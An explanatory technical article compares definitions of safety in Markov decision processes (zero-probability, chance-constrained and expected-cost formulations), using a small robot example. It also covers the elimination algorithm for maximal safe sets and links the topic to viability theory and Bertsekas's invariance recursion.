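# Safety as zero probability of entering a forbidden set: invariance, viability and chance constraints in stochastic systems

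## Markov decision models and the competing definitions of safety

In control engineering, safety usually means keeping a system out of certain states, such as a robot off the edge of a platform, two aircraft closer than the rules permit, or a vessel above its pressure limit. When chance affects what the system does next, the definition must involve probability, and writers disagree about how. The strictest definition requires the probability of ever entering a forbidden state to be exactly zero. Many control theorists instead accept a small probability of failure over a stated period, and much of the literature on learning systems limits the average amount of violation. Nearly all of these writers model the system as a Markov decision process, so the same notation works for every definition.

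### States, actions and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of repeated decisions whose results are partly random. MDPs come from the operations research of the 1950s and are now the standard model in reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability (Extended Version)* (2025) defines an MDP minimally, as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a transition probability function.

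A state is everything the model records about the system at one moment. An action is something the controller can do in that state. The transition function gives the probability P(s, a, s′) that the system moves to state s′ when the controller takes action a in state s. For a fixed s and a, these probabilities add up to one. "Markov" means that they depend only on the current state and action. Most applications also attach a reward to each step. The controller tries to make the total reward large, and safety is a constraint on how it may do so.

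Many of the transition probabilities are usually zero. The next states that have positive probability make up the support of the distribution. If an action leads to one state with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, the support contains both, and it would still contain both if the probabilities were 0.999 and 0.001. In a model with continuous states, such as a position in metres, every point may have probability zero, so the support is instead the smallest closed set that has probability one.

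A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, while a history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far, and either kind may choose actions at random. Once the policy is fixed, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a random process with no choices left to make. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard fact that a policy and an initial state together determine one probability distribution over whole histories. The probability of entering the forbidden set is therefore defined only when both are specified.

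The horizon is the number of steps considered, which may be a finite number N or infinite. With an infinite horizon, many authors weight step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that sums over endless runs stay finite.

In a finite MDP, memoryless deterministic policies are enough to minimise or maximise the probability of reaching a given set, a classical result on which *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) relies. A controller may need memory when it maximises reward subject to a tolerated probability of violation. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) lets the policy depend on features of the run so far, because its constraint applies to the run as a whole.

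### Three definitions

F is the forbidden set, s₀, s₁, s₂, … are the states the system visits, and a₀, a₁, a₂, … are the actions. The starting state and policy are fixed. The cost c is positive in F and zero elsewhere. Pr stands for probability and E for expected value, the average over all runs weighted by their probability.

| Definition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-probability safety | Pr(sₜ ∈ F for some t ≥ 0) = 0 | The probability of ever entering F is zero. |
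| Chance-constrained safety | Pr(sₜ ∈ F for some t ≤ N) ≤ δ, with δ > 0 | The probability of entering F within N steps is at most the tolerance δ. |
| Expected-cost budget | E[c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + …] ≤ d | The accumulated cost of violations, averaged over runs, is at most d. |

Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, adopt the zero-probability version for what they call safety-critical MDPs, where a single failure would be a catastrophe. Equivalently, they require the state to stay outside F at all times with probability one. Schmid and colleagues use the chance-constrained version, requiring all the states from step 0 to step N to lie in the safe set with probability at least α, so δ equals 1 − α. Control theorists call this a joint chance constraint because it covers all the steps together. The budget on expected cost defines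 the constrained MDP, and Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a common approach in safe RL. They present this budget and the whole-horizon probability constraint as two instances of one optimisation problem, and point out that the two are not equivalent.

Two policies can have the same expected cost but very different probabilities of entering the forbidden set F. Suppose each step in F costs 1. Under the first policy, 1% of runs enter F and stay there for fifty steps. Under the second, half of runs enter F for a single step. Both policies have an expected cost of 0.5, but the probability of entering F is 0.01 under the first and 0.5 under the second.

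An expected-cost budget also does not determine how damage is distributed across runs. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and after going right there is no further reward or damage. Under a budget of c on expected damage, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) at each step. For a budget of 5 that probability is 5/6, so one run in six does no damage, while about 13 per cent of runs do more than ten units. A controller that can count its moves could meet the same budget by going left exactly five times, which does the same damage in every run. The budget allows both policies, so anyone who wants to limit damage in the worst runs has to add a separate constraint.

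Formally, setting δ to zero for every N, or setting d to zero, gives the first definition, zero probability. Oh and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, calling their problem a "non-generic limiting class" of constrained MDPs, with either a budget of exactly zero or infinite costs. The three definitions might therefore be seen as one definition with different tolerances, but much of the argument between their supporters is about whether zero tolerance behaves like a small positive tolerance.

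Some definitions combine a limit on cost with a probability requirement. The chance constraint in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* requires the discounted cost of a run to stay within a budget d with probability at least 1 − δ. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven formulations, one of which requires the total cost to stay below a threshold with probability one. Although its name includes "almost surely", this formulation allows damage up to the threshold in every run. It coincides with zero-probability safety, which this report also calls "almost-sure safety", only when the threshold is zero and the cost is on F.

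### "Ever" and "at each time"

Limiting the probability of being in F at each step is a weaker guarantee than limiting the probability of being in F at any time during the run. If the probability of being in F is 1 per cent at every step and the steps are independent, the probability of being in F at least once in a hundred steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If instead 1 per cent of runs stay in F throughout and the rest never enter it, the probability is 1 per cent both at each step and over the whole run, so the per-step probability alone does not determine the whole-run probability.

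Per-step probabilities give an upper bound on the probability of ever entering F. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to connect the definitions. The sum of the per-step probabilities is the expected number of steps in F, so a policy that keeps this number below δ also keeps the probability of ever entering F below δ. The converse fails, as the run with fifty bad steps showed. A cost budget can therefore serve as a cautious substitute for a chance constraint, but it excludes some policies that satisfy the chance constraint.

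A limit on the probability of being in F at each time and the same limit on the probability of ever being in F are equivalent only when the limit is zero. If the probability of being in F is zero at every step, the probability of ever being there is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is zero even over infinitely many steps.

Averaging over time loosens the requirement further. Standard RL algorithms work on sums over steps, so *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces a safety condition on the whole run with one that holds on average. Meeting the averaged condition is necessary for safety but not sufficient, so the paper adds slack to the constraint to recover the original guarantee up to a chosen horizon.

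A system may also enter F and leave again, after which its current state does not record the visit. Omidi, Petrik and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs*, change the model so that every inadmissible state leads only to itself. The system is then in F at step N exactly when it has entered F by that step. Huh and Yang (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, instead add a flag to the state that starts at 1 and drops permanently to 0 after the first visit to F. The model assigns a cost of 1 only when the system is in F and the flag is still 1. Each run incurs this cost at most once, so the expected cost equals the probability of entering F. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) obtains the same equality by assigning the cost to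 a marker state that a run can pass through only once. When each run's violations are counted at most once in this way, the budget and the chance constraint agree, which suggests that their difference comes from how often violations are counted and has little to do with the use of an expectation.

### Safe states, safe policies and safe pairs

"The robot is safe here" can mean that some controller could keep the robot out of the forbidden set F from its present state, or that the controller actually running will do so. Huh and Yang distinguish the two in their notation. Their basic quantity is the probability of reaching F from a state s under a policy π, so it depends on both s and π. From it they derive two sets of states for a given tolerance. The first contains the states where this probability is within the tolerance under π. The second contains the states where the lowest probability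 that any policy can achieve is within the tolerance. The second set always contains the first and is often much larger. From a state that is only in the second set, π exceeds the tolerance, although another policy would meet it.

Other authors define safety either for states or for policies. Omidi and colleagues define it for states. A state belongs to their set for level α if some policy, starting there, keeps the process admissible forever with probability at least α. Raising α can only shrink the set, and α = 1 gives the zero-probability case. Schmid and colleagues say that a policy "has a safety of α" for a fixed initial state, and the same policy may have a different safety from another start. Oh and colleagues begin with a given initial state, then look for policies that are safe from every state in a certain set. That set must be controlled invariant, meaning that in each of its states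 some action keeps the next state inside the set with probability one.

Arvelo and Martins (2012), in *Control Design for Markov Chains under Safety Constraints*, define safety even more narrowly. They call a state safe if it is not forbidden and has probability zero of moving to a forbidden state at the next step. A state that is certain to lead to a forbidden state in two steps can therefore still count as safe. Their guarantee comes from also requiring the state to be recurrent, meaning that under the policy the system returns to it with probability one. They find all the states that some policy can make both safe and recurrent, and construct a policy under which a process starting in any of these states has probability zero of ever entering the forbidden set F. They contrast this with work by Arapostathis and colleagues, who require the probability distribution of the state to stay between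 fixed bounds at each time step.

### The dock, the corridor, the ledge and the slope

A small model is enough to compare the definitions. A robot is always in one of five states, and the table lists what it can do in each.

| State | Action | Next state and probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | stay | dock, 1 |
| Dock | go | corridor, 1 |
| Corridor | back | dock, 1 |
| Corridor | cross | ledge, 1 |
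| Ledge | the only action | corridor, 0.8; slope, 0.2 |
| Slope | the only action | corridor, 0.9; fall, 0.1 |

The forbidden set F contains only the fallen state, and a robot that has fallen stays fallen. The dock, the corridor, the ledge and the slope are allowed states, meaning that being there is not itself a failure. The controller has a choice only at the dock and in the corridor. On the ledge and the slope, the next state is random and the controller cannot influence it.

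### Who uses which definition

Some engineers who design for irreversible failures favor a zero-probability requirement. Oh and colleagues object to expected-cost budgets because these can still permit rare catastrophes in individual runs. Joint chance constraints are common in control theory, according to Wachi and colleagues. Omidi and colleagues, who also tolerate some probability of violation, argue that treating every disturbance as a worst case restricts a system's operating range too much when dangerous events are infrequent. Reinforcement learning researchers often prefer the cost budget, partly because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so familiar algorithms can handle both.

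The choice of definition should depend more on the nature of the violation than on convenience. Schmid and colleagues compare an office that reaches 26 °C in summer when the target was 23 °C with an airliner that crashes to save fuel. The office can return to its target temperature, so it makes sense to trade a little discomfort against cost, but the fuel saved no longer matters once the aircraft has crashed. Wachi and colleagues add that almost-sure constraints usually bring more safety and less reward, so the definition affects what a controller can achieve and, in some models, whether any acceptable controller exists.

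## The case for zero probability

In a finite MDP, requiring zero probability of entering the forbidden set is easier to work with than requiring a small probability. The exact transition probabilities don't matter, and checking single steps is enough to establish safety for runs of any length. A short algorithm can then find every state from which the controller can stay safe and every action that keeps it safe.

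### Possible and impossible transitions

Under a fixed policy, if a path of possible transitions leads from the starting state to the forbidden set F, the probability of entering F is positive, because the path's probability is a product of finitely many positive numbers. If there is no such path, the probability is zero. Safety therefore depends only on whether F can be reached from the starting state in the graph that has an arrow for each possible transition.

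A robot that crosses from the corridor can go to the ledge, then to the slope, and then fall. This path has probability 1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If the last two steps each had a probability of one in a million, the path would have probability 10⁻¹², and crossing would still violate a zero-probability requirement.

Computer scientists have long used this fact to check randomised programs. In *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995) call a program correct if it meets its specification with probability one, and they note that, as is well known, the exact probabilities do not matter for this test. They model a program without nondeterministic choices as a Markov chain. A graph search then sorts the states into those that satisfy a simple condition with probability one, those that satisfy it with probability zero, and the rest. Solving linear equations is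 necessary only to find the exact probabilities for the remaining states. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives the corresponding result for MDPs. The set of states from which some policy is safe with probability one depends only on the supports and can be computed in polynomial time.

"With probability one" can be weaker than "with certainty". A fair coin tossed repeatedly will eventually land heads with probability one, but an endless run of tails is still possible. For two-player games, de Alfaro and Henzinger (2000) distinguish winning with certainty, winning with probability one, and winning with probability arbitrarily close to one. For staying out of F in a finite MDP, all three coincide. Any entry into F happens at some finite step, along a path with positive probability, so a policy with zero probability of entering F has no path to F. If policies can bring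 the probability of entering F arbitrarily close to zero, one of them attains zero, because an optimal policy always exists.

### From one step to the whole run

Suppose that the system starts in a controlled invariant set C and that the policy always chooses an action that keeps the next state in C. To leave C, the system must at some step t be in C and at step t + 1 be outside it. Call this event Bₜ. Its probability is

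Pr(Bₜ) = Σ Pr(sₜ = s) × Pr(next state outside C, given s),

where the sum runs over the states s in C. The second factor is zero for every s, so Pr(Bₜ) = 0. There is one such event for each step, which makes countably many, so by Boole's inequality the probability that any of them happens is zero too. The system stays in C for ever with probability one. If C contains no forbidden state, the system never enters F.

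The proof does not require independent steps or a finite horizon. To verify the policy, an engineer has to check each state in C once to see where the chosen action can lead.

The argument fails if each step carries even a tiny risk, because that risk can add up over a long run. An engineer who tolerates a small risk therefore has to assess the risk over the whole run.

A guarantee that tolerates some risk can also be lost during a run. From the ledge, the robot can avoid falling for ever with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, by going back to the dock whenever it reaches the corridor. The ledge therefore belongs to the set that Omidi and colleagues define for a probability of at least α = 0.95. One time in five, however, the robot moves next to the slope, which is outside the set because the best achievable probability there is 0.9. The robot then loses its 95 per cent guarantee even though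 the controller has made no mistake. This cannot happen when α = 1, because any possible next state with a probability below one would make the first state's probability less than one too.

### The largest safe set

The union of two controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant, because every state in the union belongs to at least one of the sets, and some action keeps the next state in that set. The same reasoning works for any number of sets. The union of all controlled invariant sets that contain no forbidden state is therefore the largest such set, called the maximal safe set. For systems without randomness, control theorists call the corresponding set the viability kernel.

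The intersection of two controlled invariant sets may not be controlled invariant. Suppose a robot at a junction must turn left into one room or right into another, and can then stay in that room indefinitely. The junction and the left room together form a controlled invariant set, as do the junction and the right room. The intersection of these two sets contains only the junction, where the robot cannot stay.

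The maximal safe set contains every state from which some policy has zero probability of entering the forbidden set, even if that policy is randomized and depends on the whole history. Given such a policy and a starting state, let V be the set of states that the system visits with positive probability. V contains no forbidden state. For each state s in V, some history with positive probability ends in s, and after that history the policy takes some action a with positive probability. The system therefore visits every state that a can lead to from s with positive probability, so all of these states are in V. This makes V controlled invariant, so V lies inside the maximal safe set.

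Safety therefore requires neither memory nor randomisation. From any state in the maximal safe set, the controller can pick one action that keeps the system in the set and use it on every visit. If no such policy is safe from a given starting state, no policy that uses memory or randomisation is safe from there either.

### The elimination algorithm

The proof that a maximal safe set exists gives no practical way to find it, since a model with n states has 2ⁿ subsets. Deleting the unsafe parts of the model is much faster:

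1. Delete the forbidden states.
2. Delete every action that can lead, with any positive probability, to a deleted state.
3. Delete every state that has no action left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round deletes nothing.

In the model of the robot, the algorithm proceeds as follows.

| Round | Actions deleted | States deleted | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | the fallen state | dock, corridor, ledge, slope |
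| 1 | the slope's only action, which can lead to the fall | slope | dock, corridor, ledge |
| 2 | the ledge's only action, which can lead to the slope | ledge | dock, corridor |
| 3 | "cross", which leads to the ledge | none | dock, corridor |
| 4 | none | none | dock, corridor |

The actions "stay" and "go" remain at the dock, and "back" remains in the corridor. The ledge and the slope are allowed states, but the controller cannot guarantee safety from either.

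The algorithm must stop because a finite model has finitely many states and actions to delete. When it stops, each remaining state has an action that leads only to remaining states, so these states form a controlled invariant set without forbidden states. This set is the largest of its kind because it contains every other such set C. If the algorithm deleted any states of C, the first one it deleted must already have lost all its actions. But one of those actions led only to states in C, all of which were still present, so the algorithm could not have deleted that action. The algorithm therefore never deletes a state of C. If no states remain at the end, no policy achieves zero probability of entering the forbidden set from any starting state.

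The order of deletion also gives a lower bound on the probability of entering F from the deleted states. Let p be the smallest positive transition probability in the model. In a state deleted in round k, every action has probability at least p of leading to a state deleted earlier. From that state, the system therefore enters F within k steps with probability at least pᵏ, whatever the controller does. For the ledge, deleted in round 2, the bound is 0.1² = 0.01, and the true minimum is 0.02. So in a finite model, if no policy can make the probability of entering F from a given state zero, that probability has a positive lower bound that holds for every policy.

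A program can avoid rescanning the whole model in every round by keeping a count of the actions left in each state and checking only the arrows that lead into newly deleted states. It then examines each arrow once, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of arrows, m. *Symbolic Algorithms for Qualitative Analysis of Markov Decision Processes with Büchi Objectives* (2011) gives this O(m) bound for computing the random attractor, which for the forbidden set F is exactly the set of deleted states. For models too large to list state by state, the same paper gives a bound of O(n) symbolic steps, where n is the number of states and each step handles a set of states at once.

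The attractor grows by two rules. A state where the controller chooses joins when all its arrows lead into the attractor, and a point where chance decides joins when at least one arrow does. *Average Case Analysis of the Classical Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out that this is the same problem as reachability in an AND-OR graph, a standard structure for problems that mix "all" and "at least one" conditions. The method treats chance as an opponent who can pick any possible outcome, however unlikely. It is still in use, and *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) includes pseudocode for both the attractor and the safe region.

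Methods for computing the numerical probabilities often need the result of the graph algorithm as an input. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, describes a version that starts with the target set. It repeatedly adds every state in which each action can lead into the growing set, and stops when nothing changes. The remaining states are those whose minimum probability of reaching the target is zero. Identifying them first also reduces rounding errors when computing the other probabilities.

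Those further methods are slower or less exact. Linear programming gives exact answers but did not scale to the test models of Forejt and colleagues. Value iteration, which improves an estimate by repeated sweeps over the states, scales better, but its running time varied widely. One model with 166,016 states needed 70,681 sweeps and about six minutes, while another with nearly 1.5 million states took under four seconds. Value iteration also has no reliable stopping rule. In one example, they stopped when a sweep changed no value by more than 0.001, but the estimate for the starting state was still about 0.0015 below the true probability of 0.75. An error of that size can change whether a policy appears to meet a tolerance of 0.001, but it cannot affect a test for zero probability that makes no numerical estimate.

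A numerical method provides more information than the elimination algorithm. Omidi and colleagues give the system a reward of 1 for every step in an allowed state and make every violation permanent, so that the long-run average reward equals the probability of never leaving the allowed states. A linear program finds the highest achievable probability from each state, which for the robot would be 1 at the dock and in the corridor, 0.98 on the ledge and 0.9 on the slope. The elimination algorithm puts the ledge and the slope in the same class, although the robot is five times as likely to leave the allowed states from the slope, a difference that would matter to someone who has to rescue it.

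### A menu of actions

The elimination algorithm produces a set of states and a list of the actions left in each. For the robot, the list is "stay" or "go" at the dock and "back" in the corridor. By the composition argument, a policy that starts in the maximal safe set and uses only listed actions never enters F. The policy can be randomized, vary over time or be optimized for any reward.

The menu also contains every action that a safe policy could use. If a policy has a positive probability of taking a deleted action, the system has a positive probability of landing in a deleted state, and from there every policy has a positive probability of entering F. A policy therefore has zero probability of entering F exactly when it keeps to the menu.

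This allows an engineer to determine which actions are safe before specifying a reward. Deleting the unsafe actions leaves a smaller MDP in which every policy is safe and the usual methods for maximising reward apply unchanged. The list of safe actions stays the same when the task changes, and it is all that a safety filter for a learning program needs. However, the list is derived from the model's transition graph, so a transition missing from the model can leave a dangerous action on the list.

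A positive tolerance does not give the engineer a fixed list of safe actions for each state. Suppose that the robot may fall with probability at most 0.05 and that each crossing carries a risk of 0.02. The robot may then cross twice, with a total risk of 1 − 0.98², or about 0.040, but not three times, which would raise the risk to about 0.059. Whether "cross" is acceptable depends on how often the robot has already crossed and on what it will do later, so the engineer cannot label the action safe or unsafe just from knowing that the robot is in the corridor.

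A tolerance can also make simple policies very poor. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach–Avoid Problems*, give an example with a start state, a goal state and a state to avoid. At the start, the controller can wait, which changes nothing, or try, which usually changes nothing but sometimes ends the run. A run that ends does so in the state to avoid with probability β and at the goal otherwise. A stationary policy uses the same probabilities of waiting and trying at every step. If it ever tries, it keeps trying until the run ends, so its total risk is β however rarely it tries.

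Let β be 0.1 and the tolerated risk 0.09. The only stationary policy within this tolerance is to wait forever, which never reaches the goal. A better controller randomizes once at the start. With probability 0.9 it tries until the run ends, and otherwise it always waits. Its risk is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, exactly the tolerated level, and it reaches the goal with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. By making β smaller and adjusting the tolerance to match, Omidi, Begum and colleagues bring the difference between the two controllers' probabilities of reaching the goal as close to one as they like.

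With a tolerance of zero, the only action allowed at the start is "wait", and no policy reaches the goal. The search for a policy is much simpler, but here only because the requirement rules out every useful action. How often that happens in practice depends on the system.

### Safe states that the system keeps revisiting

The maximal safe set may include states that the system can visit only once. If the robot started on a one-way ramp leading down to the dock, the elimination algorithm would keep the ramp, even though the robot could never return to it. Arvelo and Martins add recurrence to their one-step definition of a safe state because they have in mind persistent surveillance, where a system must keep returning to as many places as possible without risking a forbidden one.

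As stated, the two conditions do not guarantee that an individual state is safe. In a fixed cycle of three states where the third is forbidden, the first state is recurrent and its next state is allowed, so it meets both conditions. Yet a system that starts there enters the forbidden state after two steps. The optimisation problem that Arvelo and Martins solve excludes such cycles because it allows no forbidden states in the system's long-run behaviour.

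The unknowns are the numbers f(s, a), the long-run share of steps on which the system is in state s and the controller takes action a. They are non-negative and add up to one. Arvelo and Martins choose them to

maximise −Σ f(s, a) ln f(s, a)

subject to two constraints. For every state s′, the share of steps spent in s′ must equal the share of steps that lead into it:

Σₐ f(s′, a) = Σₛ,ₐ P(s, a, s′) f(s, a).

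The share must be zero for every forbidden state. Together, these constraints serve the same purpose as the elimination algorithm. If f(s, a) is positive and action a can lead from s to s′, then some steps lead into s′, so s′ has a positive share and cannot be forbidden. The states with a positive share therefore form a controlled invariant set outside F.

Many choices of f satisfy the constraints, including one in which the robot stays at the dock for ever. Arvelo and Martins want the solution that covers the most states, and they find it by maximising the entropy, −Σ f ln f. This works because the slope of −f ln f becomes infinite as f approaches zero. If a solution gave zero share to a state and action that another permitted solution included, mixing in a little of the other solution would raise the entropy. The maximum-entropy solution therefore gives a positive share to every state and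 action that has a positive share in at least one permitted solution. The policy uses this solution to choose action a in state s with probability f(s, a) / Σᵤ f(s, u), where u runs over all the actions.

For the robot, the forbidden state has zero share, so no steps may lead into it and the slope must have zero share too. The same reasoning rules out the ledge and then the action "cross", leaving "stay", "go" and "back". The robot goes out as often as it comes back, so "go" and "back" have equal shares, and the entropy is largest when all three shares are one third. At the dock, the robot then stays or goes with probability one half each. This randomness comes from choosing entropy as the objective and is not required for safety.

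The paper's example has eight states and two actions, and only state 4 is forbidden. The states that can be both safe and recurrent are {1, 2, 3, 7, 8}. State 6 is excluded because both of its actions can lead to state 4. State 5 is safe by the one-step definition, but no policy can make it recurrent. In states 1 and 8, one of the two actions can lead to state 4, so the controller must choose the other. The five states in the set form two separate groups, {1, 2, 3} and {7, 8}, and the system stays in whichever group it starts in.

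Arvelo and Martins rule out the first action in state 3 for a different reason, which is that it would make states 1, 2 and 3 transient, meaning the system would eventually leave them and not come back. Their list of permitted actions can therefore be shorter than the one from the elimination algorithm, and their set of states always lies inside the maximal safe set. An engineer who cares only about avoiding F gives up some safe choices by using their method.

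Arvelo and Martins show, however, that the convex program can include other convex constraints on f, such as a limit β on the average control effort. Standard convex optimisation software can solve it. The resulting policy keeps the system out of F with probability one at every step from any state in the safe set. The effort limit holds at every step only if the system starts from the long-run distribution f. From other starting distributions, they guarantee it only in the long run, and only when the safe states form a single group that the system does not cycle through with a fixed period.

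## How the definition follows from viability and set invariance

Control theorists studied maximal safe sets before these sets were used in Markov decision processes, first for systems without randomness and then for systems with disturbances of unknown probability. Their results apply to random systems if every outcome in the support is treated as a possible disturbance. This translation is exact in a finite model, but with continuous states it is exact only if certain sets are closed. In continuous time, the condition for staying in a set is quite different.

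### Invariance and viability

In 1942 the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo studied differential equations of the form x′ = f(x), where f(x) is the velocity of the state at x. He wanted to know when a solution that starts in a closed set K, meaning a set that contains its own boundary, can remain in K. The answer depends only on the velocity at the boundary, which must point into K or along its edge. If the boundary is smooth and n(x) is the outward direction at x, the condition is

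n(x) · f(x) ≤ 0 at every boundary point x.

For a set with corners, f(x) must lie in the contingent cone T(x). A direction v belongs to this cone if there are arbitrarily small times h for which the distance from x + hv to K is negligible compared with h.

Nagumo's condition guarantees that at least one solution stays in K, but other solutions may leave. Let K be the set of numbers x ≤ 0 and let x′ = 2√|x|. The velocity at 0 is zero, so the condition holds there. One solution starting at 0 stays there, but x(t) = t² also solves the equation and leaves K immediately. K is viable if at least one solution from each starting point in K stays in it, and invariant if all of them do. When f is Lipschitz, meaning that its values at any two states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them, each starting point has only one solution, so the two properties are equivalent.

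Viability and invariance differ again once there is a controller. From the 1970s, the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin built viability theory around this difference, with economics and biology in mind as well as engineering. Let V(x) be the set of velocities that the available controls can produce at x. Under mild regularity conditions, K is viable if, for every x in K, V(x) contains at least one direction in T(x), and invariant if all of V(x) lies in T(x).

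The relevant property depends on whether the input can be chosen. A pilot chooses the rudder angle, so some angle must keep the aircraft in its corridor (viability). The pilot can't choose the wind, so the aircraft must stay in the corridor under every wind the model allows (invariance). Safety under disturbances combines the two by requiring some control that works against all disturbances.

The robot's dock and corridor form a viable set, because the controller can restrict itself to "stay", "go" and "back", but not an invariant set, because it can also choose "cross". Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, define both properties with probabilities. Their maximum invariant set contains the states from which at least one policy keeps the system in a given set, over a finite horizon, with probability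 at least p. Their minimum invariant set contains the states from which every policy does. They compute both by working backwards from the last step, maximising over controls for the first and minimising for the second.

If the given set consists of the robot's four allowed states, the dock is in the maximum invariant set even for p = 1. But a policy that crosses at every opportunity almost surely ends in a fall, so for any p above zero, the dock is not in the minimum invariant set once the horizon is long enough. A state in the minimum invariant set for p = 1 would need no safety filter, because no choice of actions could lead from there to a failure within the horizon.

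*Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999) surveys work on positively invariant sets. A system that starts in such a set stays in it as time runs forward. The survey cites 178 references and covers constrained control, robustness analysis, synthesis and optimisation.

### The recursion for the viability kernel

In discrete time a system without randomness moves from x to f(x, u) when the controller applies u. To find the viability kernel of K, start with K₀ = K and repeat

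Kₙ₊₁ = {x in Kₙ : f(x, u) is in Kₙ for some control u}.

The set Kₙ contains the states from which the controller can keep the system within the constraints for n more steps. These sets can only shrink as n increases, and their intersection is the natural candidate for the viability kernel.

Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, studied the same recursion with a disturbance w. He and Rhodes had treated finite horizons a year earlier, in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (1971). For any set Z of states he defined

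R(Z) = {x in Z : some control u gives f(x, u, w) in Z for every possible w}.

The controller can keep the system in Z from every starting point in Z exactly when R(Z) = Z. Bertsekas called such a set strongly reachable, and control theorists now call it a robust controlled invariant set. He proved that the allowed set K has a largest subset of this kind if it has any, and that a time-varying control law can achieve no more than a fixed one.

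A one-dimensional example shows how the recursion behaves with continuous states. Suppose the next state is 1.2x + u + w, where the control u is between −1 and 1, the disturbance w is between −0.4 and 0.4, and the allowed set runs from −5 to 5. Without control or disturbance, the state's distance from zero grows by a fifth at each step. If the current set is the interval from −r to r, the controller can keep the next state inside it only if 1.2|x| − 1 + 0.4 ≤ r, so the new half-width is (r + 0.6)/1.2. Starting from 5, the half-widths are 4.67, 4.39, 4.16 and so on, with 3 + 2/1.2ⁿ after n rounds. The limit is 3, where full control exactly cancels the growth and the worst disturbance, since 1.2 × 3 − 1 + 0.4 = 3.

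Unlike the elimination algorithm for finite models, this recursion never finishes. After 20 rounds the half-width is about 3.05, so a program that stopped there would return a set that is slightly too large. From 3.05, a constant disturbance of 0.4 pushes the state out of the allowed set, but only after more than 20 steps.

An engineer can avoid this error by looking for a smaller set that is certainly safe. For linear systems in several dimensions, Bertsekas constructed such sets as ellipsoids, each with a linear control law that keeps the state inside it. These ellipsoids exist if feedback can stabilise the system and the controls are strong enough relative to the disturbance. They may leave out some safe states.

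The recursion can also converge to the wrong set. Suppose a robot must choose a battery before it starts, and there is a battery for every whole number of steps. The robot fails when its battery is empty. For any number of steps fixed in advance, the robot can choose a battery that lasts longer, so the starting state belongs to every Kₙ. But no battery lasts for ever, so the starting state is not in the viability kernel. Bertsekas gave a numerical example with the same defect and explained that, in such cases, the intersection of the Kₙ contains the states from which the controller can keep the system safe for any finite number of steps, using a control law that may depend on that number.

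He also found a condition that rules this out. The intersection is the largest robust controlled invariant set if, at every round, the pairs of states and controls that keep the system in the current set form a compact set, which in Euclidean space means closed and bounded. The condition holds when the next state is f(x, u) + w with a continuous f, and the allowed states and controls form compact sets. It also holds when there are finitely many states and controls, and the recursion then reduces to the elimination algorithm.

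### From disturbances to probabilities

Bertsekas mentioned zero-probability safety in passing. He wrote that if the probabilities of the disturbances are available, one could require the state constraints to hold at each time with probability one. He needed only the set of possible disturbances, so he did not pursue this. He also noted that his formulation penalises small and large deviations equally, which may be a drawback. The same applies to the probabilistic version.

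We can apply his recursion to an MDP by replacing the set of next states that disturbances can produce with the support of the next state's distribution. Oh and colleagues define controlled invariance this way. An action is acceptable in a set Ω if that support lies inside Ω. The next state is then in Ω with probability one, because the support has probability one.

The converse requires Ω to be closed. The support is the smallest closed set with probability one, so every closed set with probability one contains it. The same argument works for a model written with disturbances if f is continuous in w and the permitted disturbances are the support of the distribution of w. If some permitted w₀ leads outside a closed set Ω, so do all disturbances close enough to w₀, because the outside is open and f is continuous. These disturbances have positive probability because w₀ is in the support, so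 the system has a positive probability of leaving Ω. For closed sets, staying inside with probability one is therefore equivalent to robustness against every disturbance in the support.

Zero-probability safety is weaker than worst-case safety, and the two can disagree if the safe set is not closed. Suppose the next state is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the current state, and ½ is the only forbidden state. The probability of landing exactly on ½ is zero at every step, and therefore over the whole run, so the system meets the zero-probability requirement from every starting point other than ½. But ½ lies in the support of the distribution, so it counts as a possible next state in a worst-case analysis, and no starting point is safe.

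The probability of entering the forbidden state is zero in this example only because that state is a single point. An engineer would have good reason to distrust this result, since a real hazard has some width. If the forbidden state becomes an interval of width one millionth around ½, the system enters it with probability one in a million at every step, and almost surely enters it eventually.

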